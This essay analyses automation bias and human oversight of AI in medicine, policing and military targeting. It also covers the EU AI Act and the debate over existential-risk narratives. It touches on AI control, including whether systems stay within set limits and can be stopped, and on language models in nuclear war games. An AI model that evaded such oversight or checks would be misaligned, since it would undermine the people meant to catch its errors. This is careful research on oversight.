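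*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI, which Dratsch's experiment did not do. Nine readers examined scans of the brain's arteries, and on some scans the software falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge that can burst. Inexperienced readers rated these scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with the false alarms. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The groups were tiny, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it does suggest that experience offers some protection.

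Software can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Some staff reportedly relied on Maven in a similar way before the Minab strike.

People also defer to other people. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert, their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. But a faulty program can mislead far more physicians than a mistaken expert, because it can give the same bad advice in hundreds of hospitals.

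### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

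People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, those who knew least about AI switched in about 20% of cases, those with a middling background in about 25%, and those who knew most in about 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Their figures count every change of answer, including improvements, so they measure reliance rather than error. In practice rounds with no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice.

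In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 young civilians from the earlier study who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by looking, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still being tested. This information made little difference to the civilians.

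Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does. The two surveys took place three years apart, and the public became more familiar with AI in between. People also weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point. And the cadets answered the survey without the pressure of a commander waiting for their answer.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably misleading. The advice was right only about half the time, so people would have had to reject nine out of ten correct suggestions. The 45% most likely includes trials in which a person's first answer was already right and didn't need to change.

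Rejecting a machine's correct advice can also be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overruling their combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Horowitz and Kahn give the opposite example of Patriot missile crews whose habit of relying on automated settings contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Training that only teaches operators to distrust the machine would prevent accidents like those involving the Patriot but cause more like the *Vincennes* shootdown.

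People don't necessarily review a machine's answers better when the machine is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct answers in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

### Doctors and language models

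A radiologist can check an AI's suggestion by looking at the marked part of the image, but checking a language model's diagnosis can take as much thought as making the diagnosis. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through written cases using conventional resources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

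*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results for the doctors. In one, doctors with access to GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the other, by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial showed that a doctor with the model was better than the model alone.

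A reviewer can even make a good machine worse. Suppose a machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but replaces a share *r* of its right answers with wrong ones. After review, the share of wrong answers is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors but changes 6% of its right answers to wrong ones raises the error rate to 10.4%.

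In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time. After seeing CORA's answers, the physicians were right in 31 of the 92 cases where it was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right. They made 128 mistakes in total, compared with the 92 they would have made by accepting every answer.

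These were multiple-choice questions that supplied all the facts, so the results don't justify removing doctors from clinics. In a clinic, someone has to examine the patient and decide what to tell the model, and the Oxford study found that much goes wrong at that stage.

The citations helped the physicians accept good answers but also made bad ones more persuasive. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only eight of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, but the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. However, wrong answers with convincing sources may have come up on harder questions. The model picks the citations, so they are less independent than they look, and a reader who sees only those passages may never learn what the other textbooks say.

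Warning doctors about the problem may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received suggestions from a language model. The researchers put serious errors into the suggestions that some of the physicians received for three of the six cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately. Because everyone in the trial had taken the course, the results can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. *AI Consilium* also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy even when the system displayed a visual explanation of its reasoning.

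### Losing the skill to check

People who use AI every day may also get worse at doing the task without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that highlights possible growths on the screen helps while it is on. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

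As Sánchez reports, Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres to study colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced the software. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and 22.4% of 648 in the three months after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

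The study was observational, so something besides the doctors' skill may have changed. Patients in the later months may have been at lower risk, or the season may have affected who came in. Once a centre had the software, doctors may also have used it more for some kinds of patients than others, which would change the mix of people they examined without it. If doctors found adenomas in 50% of high-risk patients and 20% of the rest, a drop in the high-risk share from 28% to 8% would produce the entire decline with no loss of skill. A shift that large would be hard to overlook, and the decline remained when the researchers adjusted for other factors, but a smaller shift could explain part of the decline.

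A Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
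| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards. But the results for experienced doctors don't rule out a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, so a year or more of extra practice could have hidden some loss of skill.

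Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Both studies' results could be right if doctors pay less attention while they have the software and recover once it is gone. A hospital could test this by keeping the software off on randomly chosen days and comparing its doctors' results on those days over several years.

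### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that AI and human readers can work well together comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial with 105,934 women in Sweden's public screening programme. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other arm, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Radiologists in this arm could also use the software's findings while reading.

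| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that only about 12% of mammograms had two readers.

Interval cancers are diagnosed between screening rounds, so they include tumours that screening missed. Their rate matters because a programme can find more cancers just by finding harmless ones. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that halving the reading did not raise the rate much, but it does not show that AI reduced it.

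Per 100,000 women, the AI arm found about 140 more cancers and had about 21 fewer interval cancers. The other 119 or so could be tumours that the next screening round would have found anyway, or that would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the more hopeful view because most of the additional tumours were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, though some invasive tumours grow too slowly to matter. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

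MASAI measured how well the whole arrangement worked, not how often radiologists caught the software's errors. Some cancers probably got less attention. In Norwegian records, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. If the Swedish figures were similar, about one in eight such cancers had only one reader, who may have found the low score reassuring. Screening with AI still detected a larger share of cancers overall, so the gains outweighed any losses.

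*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues found this better than two radiologists alone. Because the radiologists hadn't seen the AI result when they read the mammogram, it couldn't lead them to miss a cancer. But the method didn't save reading time, and saving time is the main reason many hospitals want AI.

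### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that laws rely far too much on human review, because people generally can't do the job these laws give them. He says the laws also do harm, because they let a government use a poor algorithm as long as a person supervises it. Officials can answer criticism of the algorithm by pointing to the supervisor, and can blame the supervisor when something goes wrong. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed supervision works, and give the public a say.

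The experiments support his first point only in part. Review often fails when the reviewer has little skill, sees the machine's answer first or has no other source of information. But the West Point cadets resisted most wrong advice, and false alarms did not sway some very experienced radiologists. In Kenya, Penda's coaching halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning. Review can be designed well, and rejecting all of it because some is useless would mean rejecting the Swedish screening programme too.

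MASAI is nevertheless a poor argument against Green, because the Swedish researchers did roughly what he asks for. They compared the software and its human readers together with the existing system, and counted the cancers each missed. As far as outsiders know, neither the Spanish police nor the Israeli or American military has tested its reviewers this way. An army could do so by slipping files on known civilians into an analyst's queue during an exercise and counting how many the analyst approves. Until someone runs such a test, the statement that a human makes the final decision identifies who is responsible but gives little idea of how many errors that person will stop.

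### The European Union's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

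The Act thus covers reviewers' skill and authority more fully than the time they have. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Its most concrete requirement applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which resembles double reading in breast screening.

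The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses the Act lists by name, including the triage of emergency patients and police assessments of who is likely to become a victim of crime. The later date is for AI in products other EU safety laws already cover, which in the Act as adopted included many medical devices.

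VioGén seems to fit the Act's description of police assessments exactly, but it may not count as AI. The Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written by people, and VioGén uses fixed weights rather than machine learning. A court might have to decide whether deriving those weights from crime statistics is enough to bring VioGén under the Act. The Act doesn't cover the British liver score, because the United Kingdom has left the EU, and it exempts systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes.

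## What the cases share, and how far the cultural-technology view explains them

Legal categories such as those in the European Union's AI Act separate systems that can go wrong in similar ways. In all seven cases, software reduced a person, place or crisis to a simpler description, and somebody then had to decide whether to act on it.

| Case | Type of system | What the description left out | Who could contest it | Human check | Alternative | Evidence on lives lost or saved |
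|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital sepsis alerts | Risk scores, and in one trial a three-item rule | The hour when a patient began to deteriorate | Nurses and doctors | A clinician examines the patient | Clinicians' own suspicion, or an older alert | Moderate for lives saved: one large randomised trial, and only after adjustment. Nobody has counted deaths from missed alarms |
| Medical chatbots | Language models | Symptoms the user didn't mention | The user, often without the knowledge to do so | None at home, a clinician in the Kenyan clinics | Search engines, health websites, a doctor | Weak: untested lawsuits, and no trial showing fewer deaths |
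| UK liver score | Two statistical models of survival | Years of life gained after the first five | Patients had no appeals process | Doctors accept or refuse each liver but can't raise a score | Local doctors' choice, or a ranking by need | Moderate: fewer deaths on the waiting list, but national sharing began at the same time |
| VioGén | Questionnaire with fixed weights | Whatever the woman didn't say or the police didn't find out | Officers, who may raise the level but not lower it | An officer, who keeps the rating about 95% of the time | Police judgement alone | Weak: many victims had low ratings, but nobody has compared the score with officers |
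| Lavender | Rating that reportedly learned from known militants | Whether a person fought, and who was using the phone | Nobody on the list | Reportedly about 20 seconds per name | Slower research on each target | Strong that strikes on homes killed civilians, weak on how many died because of Lavender |
| Minab | Targeting platform with computer vision and an added language model | The building's conversion into a school | Analysts, whose notes didn't reach the target database | Reviews that left the old entry in place | The same database with slower planning | Strong that about 160 people died, weak on Maven's share in causing it |
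| Nuclear simulations | Language models | Civilian deaths, which didn't count in the main game's score | Nobody within the game | None in the games | Human advisers | None, because no real decision followed |

The deaths are most certain in the two wars, but it is harder there than in the other cases to establish how much the software contributed. Hospitals have better evidence of the software's effect because they record patients' outcomes and can switch an alert on in one ward before another. The people at risk also differ in how much they can do about a mistake. A nurse can question an alert on a patient's behalf, but a man on Lavender's list would not have known he was on it.

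### Harm without intention

The cultural-technology view is strongest in explaining how harm can occur on a huge scale without a machine that has goals. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) give an example that involves no computers. In Maoist China, provincial statistics systematically exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

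Suppose a province harvests 100 tonnes of grain, its people need 60, and the state takes 30% of the reported harvest. If officials report the true harvest, 70 tonnes remain. If they report 150 tonnes, the state takes 45 and leaves 55, so the false report causes a famine even though the collectors applied the same rule in both cases.

The comparison with Minab is imperfect, because Chinese officials inflated their figures on purpose, whereas the label on the school building had once been accurate. But in both cases the people giving orders relied on a summary and had no routine way to find out that it was wrong.

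A summary is especially dangerous when nobody outside the system can check it. Baker's *Kill Chain* (2026) describes how the US Air Force scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail during the Vietnam War, and how computers in Thailand used their signals to direct aircraft to supply convoys. The North Vietnamese fooled the sensors with recordings of truck engines. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks over the campaign, but according to the CIA, the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks believed to be in North Vietnam. The only measure of how well the system worked was its own output. Lavender's reported accuracy of 90% has a milder form of this weakness if the people who checked it used the same loose definition of a militant as the people who trained it.

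Reviews don't help much if each relies on the one before. Baker borrows the term "circular reporting" from Jon Lindsay, a former navy intelligence officer who studied the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The documents in that target's file seemed to confirm one another but repeated a single error. Suppose three reviewers each miss a wrong entry 20% of the time. The entry gets past all three 0.8% of the time if they check it against separate evidence, but 20% of the time if the second and third only confirm that the first approved it.

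*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article carrying Bloomberg's reporting, cites officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry who say the Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day of the war. This is the most specific public claim that Maven had a part in selecting the school, though it rests on unnamed officials and an unpublished report. Preparing lists of proposed targets took several minutes, compared with hours of staff time in earlier wars. Nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, partly because of the staff cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. Those teams map the civilians around a target, so they might have looked at evidence that the other reviewers had no reason to seek. The officials don't know whether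 this would have prevented the strike.

Rare cases cause harm in a different way. Software applies the pattern it has already learned, while a person, such as Hart in Nevada, may notice that something is odd. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who add that officials can use an unusual case to refine their understanding of the policy.

Every description leaves something out, including those that work. The Swedish breast-screening software reduced each mammogram to a score from 1 to 10, and the programme found more cancers with it. Loss of information therefore can't by itself explain why some systems fail and others don't. Farrell and Shalizi ask a more useful question: when do software and institutions compensate for each other's blind spots, and when do they reinforce them? The cases suggest that a second opinion helps most when it draws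 on different evidence. In Kenya, GPT-4o checked the patient's record, while the clinical officer had examined the patient. At Minab, Maven and the people using it apparently started from the same wrong entry.

### Whether the view covers risk scores

Only two of the seven cases are mainly about language models. The 2025 Science paper was about large models, so a critic could fairly object that its argument doesn't cover a Spanish questionnaire or a British survival formula.

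Farrell and Shalizi say they focus on language models, but they also apply the idea of coarse-graining to other AI. Social media platforms, for example, represent users and posts in simplified form and match the two to predict what someone will want to see. A risk score is a cruder simplification, and it can create winners and losers in the same way. The reply is convincing for social technologies. VioGén sorts women into levels so that a police force can divide up its officers' time, which closely matches what Farrell and Shalizi mean by coordination through simplified information.

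The liver score is weaker evidence for the other half of the theory, which holds that large models transmit what people have written without checking whether it is true. Its designers fitted the score to records of how long patients lived. Those records can contradict what doctors believe, so the score was based partly on evidence from the world, which Yiu and colleagues say discovery requires. It still failed younger patients, mainly because its designers chose to count only five years of survival.

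Other scores come closer to imitation. Epic dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, so its first model learned partly to predict what doctors would do. Lavender was reportedly trained on data about people whom intelligence staff had already labelled as operatives. VioGén is somewhere in between, because its designers used records of repeat attacks, but only those that reached the police. How much to trust such a system depends more on what it learned from than on whether it is a language model. A system fitted to outcomes can reveal that the experts were wrong, whereas one fitted to the experts' labels will tend to repeat their mistakes and will look accurate if the same experts grade it.

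The idea's breadth is also a weakness. If prices, harvest reports, questionnaires and chatbots are all coarse-grainings, the argument gives people good reasons to fear bad records but few to fear AI in particular. Farrell and Shalizi do point to one way large language models differ. It is practically impossible to know what a model discards, because its internal representations are often obscure and some may not correspond to any human concept, and this makes the loss especially hard to compensate for. Eticas could read VioGén's questions and complain about what they missed, but a patient whom a chatbot misunderstands has no such list to read.

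### When to refuse a system

A hospital manager could accept all of this and still not know whether to buy a sepsis alert. Both of Epic's models simplify the patient, and both depend on a disputable definition of sepsis. Only testing showed that the second was better, for example because a larger share of its alarms were correct at the same sensitivity. Farrell and Shalizi acknowledge this limitation. They write that a complex description is by definition more likely to be accurate than a stylised argument, "although often far less useful", and they decline to make strong predictions.

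Their defenders could reply that the manager can use the view to decide what to test, and the liver score supports them. The patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, before the scheme had started. Asking what a system leaves out, and who loses by it, can expose a bad design while it is still easy to change.

To turn the question into a rule, an army needs numbers that the cultural-technology view doesn't supply. Suppose that each year one military site in 1,000 changes to civilian use. Among 13,000 targets with ten-year-old files, about 130 would now be civilian sites. With one-year-old files, there would be about 13. An army could estimate the real rate by re-examining a random sample of its targets, then use it to decide how old a file may be before commanders must order new images. The view explains why files go out of date, but it doesn't establish how often they do or how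 many civilian deaths are too many.

Institutions can also give some people the job of slowing decisions down. Baker describes Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the air operations centre that ran strikes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some of the shifts there and reconsidered risks more methodically than their American colleagues. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. But the British also had stricter rules of engagement and may have handled different targets, so Fyfe's comparison can't show that delay itself saved lives.

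Since then the US Army has worked to remove such delays. In its exercises with Maven, 20 soldiers did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people in 2003, and by 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 decisions an hour. Split among 20 people, that leaves each person 72 seconds per decision. A person could look up a building on a map in that time, but could hardly go through ten years of satellite images. If an army can't give its reviewers more time, it has a good reason to strike fewer targets.

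### Whether fear of superintelligence distracts people

Farrell and colleagues think the story about superintelligent agents is harmful as well as mistaken, because it "actively distracts" from real problems. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker makes a similar complaint and suggests a motive. She thinks technology leaders with money in AI know that fear of a distant catastrophe can draw attention away from the harm their products do now. If she is right about the effect, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about problems such as bias and job losses.

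Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the groups would see different content in similar prose. Participants then rated outcomes of each kind. The table gives the main effects of the headlines about existential risk, compared with no headlines:

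| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect.

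Only one of the six estimates for immediate harm points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. Study 3 found a small rise, and its reported *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.42 would be hard to reconcile with that result. But half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement. Some distraction remains possible in some settings, but there is no consistent sign of it.

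Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones. They also considered the immediate harms more likely, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Across the studies, participants worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi's conclusion that the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

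Participants gave these ratings between February and June 2024, long before the Minab strike. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender, which doesn't make them representative of the whole public. The immediate harms that worried participants most also aren't the ones in the seven cases. Someone can worry a lot about losing a job to AI without having considered that a hospital alert or a target list might be wrong.

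*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes more generally from the experiments that one worry about AI usually reinforces another. Study 1 fits this conclusion, because the headlines about existential risk also raised concern about immediate harms. But the effect was smaller in Study 3 and not statistically significant, so the experiments are stronger evidence that existential worries don't distract people from immediate harms than that they make people more concerned about them.

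They also don't settle what happens to legislators and funders, who have limited time and money. A survey participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee with time for ten hearings can't add one on extinction without dropping another. Reading five headlines is also a much weaker influence than years of lobbying. To look for distraction in parliaments, researchers could count hearings and bills on each kind of harm before and after a surge of warnings about extinction, and compare countries where the warnings got more or less attention. For funding, they could check whether foundations cut their grants for work on present harms when they began funding work on existential risk.

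What is known about politicians is anecdotal, but at least one group of them heard the warnings without losing sight of present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

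Hope about AI may be a more serious distraction than fear of it. Shortly after Donald Trump won his second term, Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE, the project to cut the US federal government, whether dismissing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. This is one unnamed person's opinion, and nothing connects it to the later cuts in the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams. But an official who expects AI to replace experts within a few years has less reason to keep the ones who check it.

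### Who is overstating what

Baker thinks dread of AI protects the people responsible for the Minab strike, because calling it an "AI problem" gives them "a place to hide". Members of Congress asked how much AI the military had used, and journalists asked whether Claude could be trusted to obey orders. Fewer people, he argues, asked who had authorised the war or whether the strike was a crime.

His complaint fits much of the early coverage, but interest in the software didn't stop others from investigating the people involved. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". But blaming people can also hide other causes. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says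 He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is very likely right, but that doesn't explain why some staff expected Maven to catch old data. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that it isn't uncommon for military users to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. If investigators looked only for the person who gave the order, they could miss that misunderstanding and leave it uncorrected for the next war.

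Other critics worry that delaying AI would do harm. Jecker and her co-authors argue that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from benefits in medicine, such as software that helps radiologists identify high-risk patients. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis warns that exaggerated fear can lead to laws that stifle economies and hurt poorer people most.

Delaying a useful medical tool can kill patients. If the adjusted result of the Saudi sepsis trial is right, and a hospital group with 50,000 similar patients a year waited a year to install the alert, about 240 more of them would die. If the alert has no effect on deaths, waiting would cause no extra deaths and would spare some patients unnecessary antibiotics. The Saudi researchers introduced the alert in stages, which let them put it to use while testing its effects. Neither Jecker nor Lewis gives an example of a medical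 tool that fear of superintelligence has delayed. Haste has been at least as real a problem, since hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's first model before independent researchers exposed its weaknesses.

Lewis also argues from history, calling AI the latest in a series of panics, including fears of famine and overpopulation, that all proved wrong. One of his examples is a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time, which he considers refuted because Covid-19 killed seven million in three years. But a warning can be worth heeding even if its estimate is several times too high. Lewis also accepts that nuclear weapons were an exception and a real threat to civilisation. His examples therefore show that people often overestimate dangers, but not that they can safely ignore the next one.

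*Big bang, low bar* defends taking such dangers seriously, in reply to critics such as the editors of Nature, who urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. The idea in the title is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should prepare for it. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*, it is worth taking when

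p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the loss is 1,000 times the cost, a probability above 0.1% is enough. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5% if AI reaches human-level intelligence. Even a tenth of that estimate, 0.5%, would be above the threshold.

The rule is weak when *L* is the whole human future. Almost any precaution then seems justified, however burdensome, so the decision depends on an estimate of *p* that nobody knows how to check, and on whether the precaution would work. Both are much easier to estimate for present systems. Among thousands of targets from a manually updated database, some errors were nearly certain, and a second look at the images would have taken a few minutes. The argument for precaution is therefore stronger for target lists and hospital alerts than for superintelligence,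 where people usually make it.

A calm description of AI could weaken precaution against both. An official who hears that AI is just another bureaucratic technology may conclude that existing procedures are good enough. Farrell and colleagues reject that conclusion, and their examples include a famine that killed 30 million people, but some readers may still draw it. Hoes and Gilardi's method could measure the effect. Researchers would show some people headlines that compare AI to print or bureaucracy, and then ask how strictly governments should regulate it.

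### What present harms say about future systems

People sometimes treat the present cases as evidence about superintelligence, either as a first taste of losing control or as proof that the machines are too stupid to be a threat. An event *E* should change someone's confidence in a forecast *F* only if it is more likely when the forecast is true than when it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(E | F) / P(E | not F)

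An old database entry could have led to the strike on Minab whether or not later AI systems will escape human control. The strike was then about equally likely in either case, so someone who put the chance of such an escape at 5% before the strike should still put it at 5%.

Some details may matter a little more. If commanders did bypass warnings that their intelligence was out of date, that is a bad sign for how armies would handle more powerful systems. Suppose someone put the chance of losing control of AI at 5%, and thought such behaviour one and a half times as likely in a world where that will happen as in one where it won't. They would raise their estimate to about 7%. But this evidence is about commanders, and a more careful army would heed the warnings even with the same technology.

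Failures of ability are also limited evidence about forecasts of superintelligence, which concern systems that don't exist yet. When ChatGPT Health sent patients with severe asthma to a doctor instead of a hospital, it showed a weakness in the January 2026 version. Developers may fix one weakness quickly while another persists, and a system can be dangerously capable at one task and unreliable at another. If the chatbot had got every case right, that wouldn't have shown that a later model would pursue its own goals.

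Farrell and Shalizi say they aren't trying to test their approach against forecasts of AGI, but they describe the expectation that AGI will make today's problems irrelevant as a hope rather than a "rational forecast". They have good reason not to let that hope excuse neglecting present problems, but their historical examples can't show how capable AI will become. Better evidence comes from testing how long the newest systems can work without help, whether they stay within the limits people set, and whether their developers can reliably stop them when they don't.
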